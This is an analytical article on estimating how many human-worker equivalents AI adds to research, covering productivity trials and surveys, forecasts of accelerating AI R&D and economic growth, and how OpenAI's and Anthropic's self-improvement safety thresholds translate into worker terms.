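Only METR's first trial has both the developers' own estimate and a measured effect for the same work. The developers believed they were 1.25 times as fast with AI, but the measured figure was 0.84, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the Anthropic staff's figure of 4 by 1.5 would give 2.7. This is only a rough indication of how much the bias could matter, because there is no good reason to assume that people with much better tools and more practice overestimate by the same factor.

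METR found other signs of exaggeration in its survey. Seven respondents gave an uplift of at least ten on two or more measures of value. METR could check public results from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial or because their work benefits less from AI. METR suggests that companies survey managers or people who study productivity, who may be better able to judge how much more their colleagues achieve.

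Survey results also appear in *system cards*, the reports that developers publish about new models. According to METR, Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 used surveys of fewer than 20 people. The card for Mythos Preview used the poll of 130 employees, but also stated that AI was "well short of" doubling the overall pace of the company's progress. These results are hard to reconcile. Kwa calculates, using Redwood Research's formula for research progress, that staff who work about 3.5 times as fast would double the pace even without more computing power. If the formula is roughly right, the median employee's estimate was too high. Anthropic also thinks the true gain was somewhat lower than that estimate.

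Another approach is to measure how quickly a company's models improve. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises an 11-week study in which METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the increase. If so, AI assistance alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level.

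That figure matches Kwa's estimate of research progress, but both are uncertain. METR's estimate of the overall acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when they include other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers.

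### Converting a measured uplift into workers

The increase at Microsoft can serve as an example of how to get from a field study to N. Suppose 1,000 engineers adopt agents and, as in Savelieva's study, merge 24 per cent more pull requests, and assume that output rises by the same percentage. The formula N = (u^(1/λ) − 1) × H then gives:

- If output is proportional to headcount (λ = 1), N = (1.24 − 1) × 1,000 = 240 workers.
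- If returns diminish so that output grows with the square root of headcount (λ = 0.5), N = (1.24² − 1) × 1,000 ≈ 538 workers.

Savelieva acknowledges that the number of merged pull requests does not measure their value. If the additional requests are worth half as much as the others on average, output rises by only 12 per cent, and N falls to 120 workers when λ = 1 and about 254 when λ = 0.5. N can therefore depend as much on the value of the extra work as on the returns to headcount.

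Measurement uncertainty can matter even more. For the ten original developers in METR's second trial, the confidence interval runs from a 38 per cent reduction in time to a 9 per cent increase, or an uplift of 1.61 to 0.92. For 1,000 similar developers with λ = 1, N could be from 613 to −83. A negative N means a smaller team without AI would do just as well. With λ = 0.5, the range widens to about 1,600 to −158 workers.

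The extra workers in these two examples also have different tools. METR's trial compared work with AI to work without any generative AI, so its N refers to workers without generative AI. The study at Microsoft measured what command-line agents added to the tools engineers already used, so the 240 or 538 additional engineers would also have those existing tools, including any other AI.

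## Worker equivalents in forecasts of AI research and growth

Studies of today's tools give small and uncertain values of N, often less than the size of the existing workforce. Forecasters usually care more about how fast N will grow, because even a small N soon becomes large if it multiplies every year.

### Twenty-five times as many AI researchers a year

MacAskill and Moorhouse get their 25-fold growth rate by multiplying two trends. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5 in late 2022, and by early 2025 a model with a better score on a broad test of knowledge cost about $0.04. The computing power available to run models also grows about 2.5-fold a year. If companies used both gains to run more copies of equally able models, they could run 25 times as many each year, while human research effort grows by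 about 4 per cent a year.

The tenfold figure is the less certain of the two. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for it on the grounds that training compute, adjusted for better methods, also grows about tenfold a year, and that each doubling roughly halves the cost of running a model. But one result they cite in a footnote implies that halving the cost of running a language model takes four times the training compute. A tenfold increase would then cut the cost by a factor of only 3.2, and the number of copies would grow about eightfold a year.

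The next table shows total effort, H + N, at the 25-fold rate around the time of parity, when N = H. H is the human workforce in the year of parity.

| Years after parity | Human effort | AI effort | Total | Growth in total over one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.96H | 0.04H | 1.00H | 8% |
| 0 | H | H | 2H | 2-fold |
| 1 | 1.04H | 25H | 26H | 13-fold |
| 2 | 1.08H | 625H | 626H | 24-fold |

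In the year after parity, the total grows 13-fold instead of 25-fold because half the effort at the start of that year is human. A year before parity, AI adds only about 4 per cent to human effort, which a survey or a small trial could easily miss. Someone who waited for clear evidence that AI was raising total effort might therefore have less than a year left before parity.

With λ = 0.75, a 13-fold increase in effort would make research nearly seven times as fast, not 13 times, and discoveries also get harder to make as a field advances. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would require effort to grow at least 600-fold over that decade, nearly doubling every year. Even in their conservative scenario, where training runs have stopped growing, AI effort after parity grows fivefold every year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. Their conclusion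 could therefore hold even if the 25-fold figure is far off.

### Whether 25 times as many copies do 25 times as much

MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that AI research effort, measured in equivalent human researchers, grows in proportion to the number of AI researchers. But the number of human equivalents depends on output, so running 25 times as many AI copies need not multiply it by 25.

Suppose H people produce H^λ without AI, and C copies of an AI researcher produce C^μ without people, where μ (mu) describes the returns to adding copies. The equivalent human workforce is the N for which N^λ = C^μ, so

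N = C^(μ/λ).

The table uses λ = 0.75 and 25 times as many copies, starting from parity.

| Returns to copies (μ) | N multiplies by | Total effort multiplies by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| 0.6 | 13 | 7.1 |
| 0.75 | 25 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 48 | 24 |

The assumption holds when μ = λ. It can hold even if the copies get in one another's way, as long as they do so no more than people would. If the copies work together better than people do, N grows faster than the number of copies.

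There are good reasons to think they might. Copies do not become less able as their number rises, unlike recruits to a growing profession. New copies can also start with everything their colleagues know, without years of training, and can share code and experiment records. Developers could spend their extra computing power on smarter models instead of more copies, and presumably would if that achieved more. For this reason, MacAskill and Moorhouse think 25-fold growth is probably an underestimate. They add that growth would be 75-fold if they included Anthropic's informal estimate that improvements made after a model's main training are worth another factor of three a year. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* predicts that automated researchers will soon outnumber today's leading human AI researchers by orders of magnitude, and that AI progress will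 be much faster as a result.

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) raises the main objection. A company that doubles all its inputs can make at least twice as many goods by repeating what it already does, but two research teams that do the same work make only one discovery between them. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful parts and combine the results.

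Standard growth models include diminishing returns, but they still allow arbitrarily fast progress if enough researchers work at once. Trammell finds this implausible because no number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. The engineers would need several rounds of finding, building and testing improvements.

Trammell therefore proposes that useful research effort equals the smaller of the effort available and the effort that a field's current tools and organisation can absorb. Software that coordinates teams of agents raises this limit, as do simulators that let engineers test many designs at once. As an invented example, suppose a field can absorb only 10H. If total effort grows 13-fold, from 2H to 26H, useful effort grows only fivefold, from 2H to 10H.

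The outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises as fast as the number of researchers, the standard forecast is right. A somewhat slower rise would delay an explosion in AI capabilities, and a much slower one could prevent it, in which case growth would be faster than today's but no longer accelerating.

Copies of one model also tend to think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred physicists with Einstein's mind might have developed quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Niels Bohr together. He considers this a severe limitation of current AI, but expects developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more diverse than human ones. He also expects a large one-time improvement in coordination when machines replace human teams, though any ceiling would still be finite.

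There is very little evidence about μ. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and measuring how much progress they make in a fixed time. To get N from the results, researchers would also need to know how human teams of different sizes do on the same problem. Estimates of λ based on past data may be a poor guide, since research workforces have grown by a few per cent a year, while the forecast is for about 25-fold growth.

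### More researchers, faster researchers and limited experiments

Developers can use extra computing power to let each AI researcher think for longer instead of running more of them. With λ = 0.75, 25 times as many researchers produce about 11 times as much. If researchers who work 25 times as fast produce 25 times as much, matching their output at the old speed would take about 73 times as many researchers. A forecast based only on the number of copies would miss this difference.

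Faster researchers are worth more than additional ones because research often has to happen in sequence. Suppose a project needs ten experiments, one after another, and each takes a week of planning and a week of computing, for a total of 20 weeks. Having 25 times as many researchers might halve the planning time, since they could compare more designs at once but would still have to understand each result before planning the next experiment. The project would then take 15 weeks. Researchers who think 25 times as fast would finish all the planning in less than half a week and the project in 10.4 weeks. Neither group could finish in less than ten weeks without faster chips or smaller experiments.

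Progress therefore does not rise in proportion to labour, because research also depends on experiments. If the 13-fold rise in effort is equivalent to a nearly sevenfold rise in speed, Redwood Research's formula, described earlier, implies that AI research goes only about 2.9 times as fast with the same computing power for experiments. If that computing power also grows 2.5-fold, research goes about 4.4 times as fast. The AIs doing the research also need chips, so running more AIs can leave fewer chips for experiments.

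An episode at OpenAI suggests that its researchers have more work than their computing power can support. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and in the following week the computing power that certain training workloads used for those models fell by 59.2 per cent. Researchers moved work to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the decline. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

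MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments and equipment will slow research down, but doubt that this will prevent a century of progress in a decade. Fast progress in mathematics and simulation could make up for slow progress in medicine, and researchers could reuse old data and plan experiments far more carefully. To allow for physical limits, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that such a decade would require a 10,000-fold increase in effort instead of roughly 1,000-fold.

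### The AI R&D progress multiplier

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of the AI 2027 scenario of how AI might develop, uses an *AI R&D progress multiplier* instead of counting workers. A multiplier of 5 means that a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in five weeks without any AI from after 2024. Computing power stays roughly constant in both cases, so the multiplier excludes progress from buying more chips.

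The table gives their median forecasts, which assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Time to the next milestone for people alone | Time with AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years* | 4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 5 months |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | |

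*Kokotajlo and Lifland also give a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher.

The forecast estimates how long each step would take with AI's help by simulating progress with a speed multiplier that rises gradually from one milestone to the next. If the multiplier averages around 12, work that would take people alone four years takes about four months. The inputs are very uncertain. For example, the 80 per cent interval for how long people alone would take to get from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher is 2.3 to 380 years.

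The number of worker equivalents can grow far more than the speed of research. A company with a superhuman coder can, by definition, run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. This is equivalent to 900 top coders for every researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that coding would become about 100 times as fast, but research only five times as fast, because people would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next.

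In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Kokotajlo, Lifland and two colleagues substantially revised their model. They renamed the multiplier "AI software R&D uplift" and added computing power for experiments as an input. They also corrected an error in the old model, which had implied that if AI permanently doubled research productivity, software would permanently improve twice as fast, even though each improvement is harder to find than the last. These and other changes made their median date for full automation of coding about three to five years later. They consider the number of parallel workers a much less natural unit than the quality of *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. When computing power limits the number of experiments, choosing better ones may help more than adding staff.

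Their forecasts then moved earlier again. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by April 2026. The Automated Coder is the point at which a company would rather lose its programmers than its AI.

The latest version, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, relies mainly on coding uplift. Kokotajlo starts from the twofold uplift mentioned earlier and estimates that uplift minus one, the part that AI adds, doubles every five months. To reach the Automated Coder's uplift of 20, this quantity must grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, so the forecast is spring 2028. If today's uplift is only 1.2, the same method gives a date about a year later.

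Staff surveys at Anthropic are the main evidence for the doubling time. Estimates of uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one grew 12-fold, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthen this to 3.5 months because the model Mythos Preview was unusually good for its date, and Kokotajlo lengthens it further out of respect for colleagues who expect slower growth. Subtracting one makes the result sensitive to small errors in the early surveys. If the true starting uplift was 1.1, uplift minus one grew 30-fold, and if it was 1.4, only 7.5-fold. Both cases assume an error of 0.15, and staff in METR's first trial misjudged their uplift by more than that.

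This trend also provides a rough check on the 25-fold forecast. If output is proportional to headcount, uplift minus one equals N/H, so a five-month doubling time means N grows about 5.3-fold a year. With λ = 0.5, N would grow about 13-fold in the first year. Both rates are far above human growth but well below 25-fold. They cover only coding at a few companies, and the number of copies could still have grown 25-fold if many of the extra copies did less valuable work.

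In February, METR (2026) published a simpler model, with eight parameters to the AI Futures model's 33. Its median forecast is that AI will do over 99 per cent of AI research and development by late 2032. In most simulations, research output rises 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035, even though the model's assumptions about automation are deliberately conservative. A forecast of very fast progress therefore doesn't depend on the details of the larger model, but both models extend recent trends in computing power and algorithms well beyond the data.

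### What if AI could do all remote work?

Epoch AI has estimated how much the US economy would grow if AI could do all remote work but no physical work. It used the model GPT-4o to classify the tasks in O*NET, a US government-sponsored database of occupations. About 34 per cent of tasks could be done remotely, but the five most important tasks were all remote in only 13 per cent of occupations. An earlier study had found that people could do 37 per cent of jobs entirely from home. Epoch AI suggests that the pandemic, which prompted that study, changed people's standards for what counts as adequate remote work.

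The effect on the economy depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution between remote and other work, and Epoch AI's estimates vary widely:

- As a pessimistic lower bound, it uses 0.5, a common value for food and other goods, since a hungry person can't eat a refrigerator.
- For skilled and unskilled labour, most of 682 published estimates are between 1 and 3. The true value may be closer to 4, because journals seem to favour low estimates.
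- Data from the COVID-19 pandemic give 12.9, though Epoch AI warns against trusting the exact number. US output fell by only about 9 per cent when roughly a third of workers moved to remote work.

Epoch AI multiplies the amount of remote labour by 100 to 1,000 and assumes that about half of the displaced remote workers move to other jobs. US output then doubles if the elasticity is 0.5 and grows more than tenfold if it is 10. The following table repeats a simplified version of the calculation, with remote work initially making up 34 per cent of the economy.

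| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times the remote labour | Output with 1,000 times the remote labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 times | 1.9 times |
| 1 | 5.6 times | 12 times |
| 4 | 26 times | 241 times |
| 10 | 31 times | 303 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the economy soon runs out of physical work to combine with the remote work, so the extra 900 per cent of digital workers adds almost nothing. If none of the displaced workers changed jobs, output would rise only about 1.5-fold. Higher elasticities give enormous increases, but the calculation includes only labour. Output could not grow 300-fold unless factories, energy and materials also grew enormously.

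The pandemic may also be weak evidence for a high elasticity. An accountant who starts working from home does the same tasks in another place. This shows that a large share of work can be remote, but not that more accounting can make up for a shortage of nurses. Epoch AI acknowledges this explanation and argues that the effect of automation would be very large either way. That is right, but a doubling and a tenfold increase are very different forecasts. If 60 per cent of work can be remote and the elasticity is 0.5, output rises at most about 4.4-fold.

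Epoch AI's scenario would require tens of billions of digital workers, far more than the hundreds of millions of full-time equivalents in its estimate for the end of 2027. It calculates that ten billion of them would need about 250 million H100 chips at full efficiency. At the 5 to 30 per cent efficiency it assumed for OpenAI's chips, the same workers would need 0.8 billion to 5 billion H100s.

### Safety thresholds stated in workers

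AI companies also use comparisons with workers to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* includes a category for AI self-improvement because models that speed up AI research could become harder to control. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" threshold when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. If the unit is such an engineer, this threshold is the same as parity (N = H).

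According to the online essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, the higher "Critical" threshold is met by either a research agent that outperforms human scientists or a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, sustained for several months. The essay criticizes the fivefold speedup as too permissive and notes that Anthropic has used a factor of two.

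These thresholds are further apart than they look. The table converts them with Redwood Research's formula, holding computing power fixed.

| Threshold | Pace of AI research | N if λ = 0.75 | N if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant for every researcher | 1.2 to 1.3 times | H | H |
| Research goes twice as fast | 2 times | 4.4H | 11H |
| Research goes five times as fast | 5 times | 48H | 347H |

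Anthropic's comparison with an entry-level researcher concerns a model's ability, not how much work it does. In March 2025, version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy split the threshold for AI research into two levels. The lower level was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher, and the higher was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress. A model could reach the lower level even if the company had enough chips to run only one copy, in which case its output would equal that of about one junior researcher. A model could also fall short of the lower level but add far more than a junior researcher's output by helping senior staff.

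Anthropic has since changed what its thresholds do. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had previously promised to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, from February 2026, was the policy's largest revision so far. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, starts with recommendations for the whole industry. It also requires Anthropic to publish Risk Reports and sets rules for redactions and external review.

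OpenAI staff write a Capabilities Report on whether a model has crossed a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the report and advises the company's leadership, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. In 2025 the group decided that o3 and o4-mini were below the High threshold for self-improvement, as OpenAI reported when it released them. The online essay's objections are that self-improvement was the only category in the report on GPT-5.5 that no outside evaluator had tested, and that OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or say how many months "several" means.

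A direct test of the High threshold would compare researchers given the AI with researchers given a human assistant who has 2024 tools. The human assistants would need months to learn the job, and METR's experience suggests that many researchers would refuse to work without AI. Testing whether the AI matches an entry-level researcher is more practical. A company could give the AI everything it asks of a new employee for several months, including vague requests and changes of plan, and have managers judge the work without knowing who did it. A set of separate tasks would not be enough. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", but it uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction.

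The pace of research is even harder to test. METR's October 2026 estimates for Anthropic, described earlier, were too uncertain to confirm or rule out a doubling. The essay on OpenAI's threshold proposes instead that developers stop when an independent body finds that a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person two months. This task-based limit would be clearer than a comparison with workers. But Kokotajlo warned in the December 2025 forecast that creating such tasks and timing people on them becomes exponentially more expensive as the tasks get longer, and he worried that METR might have to give up these measurements by 2027.
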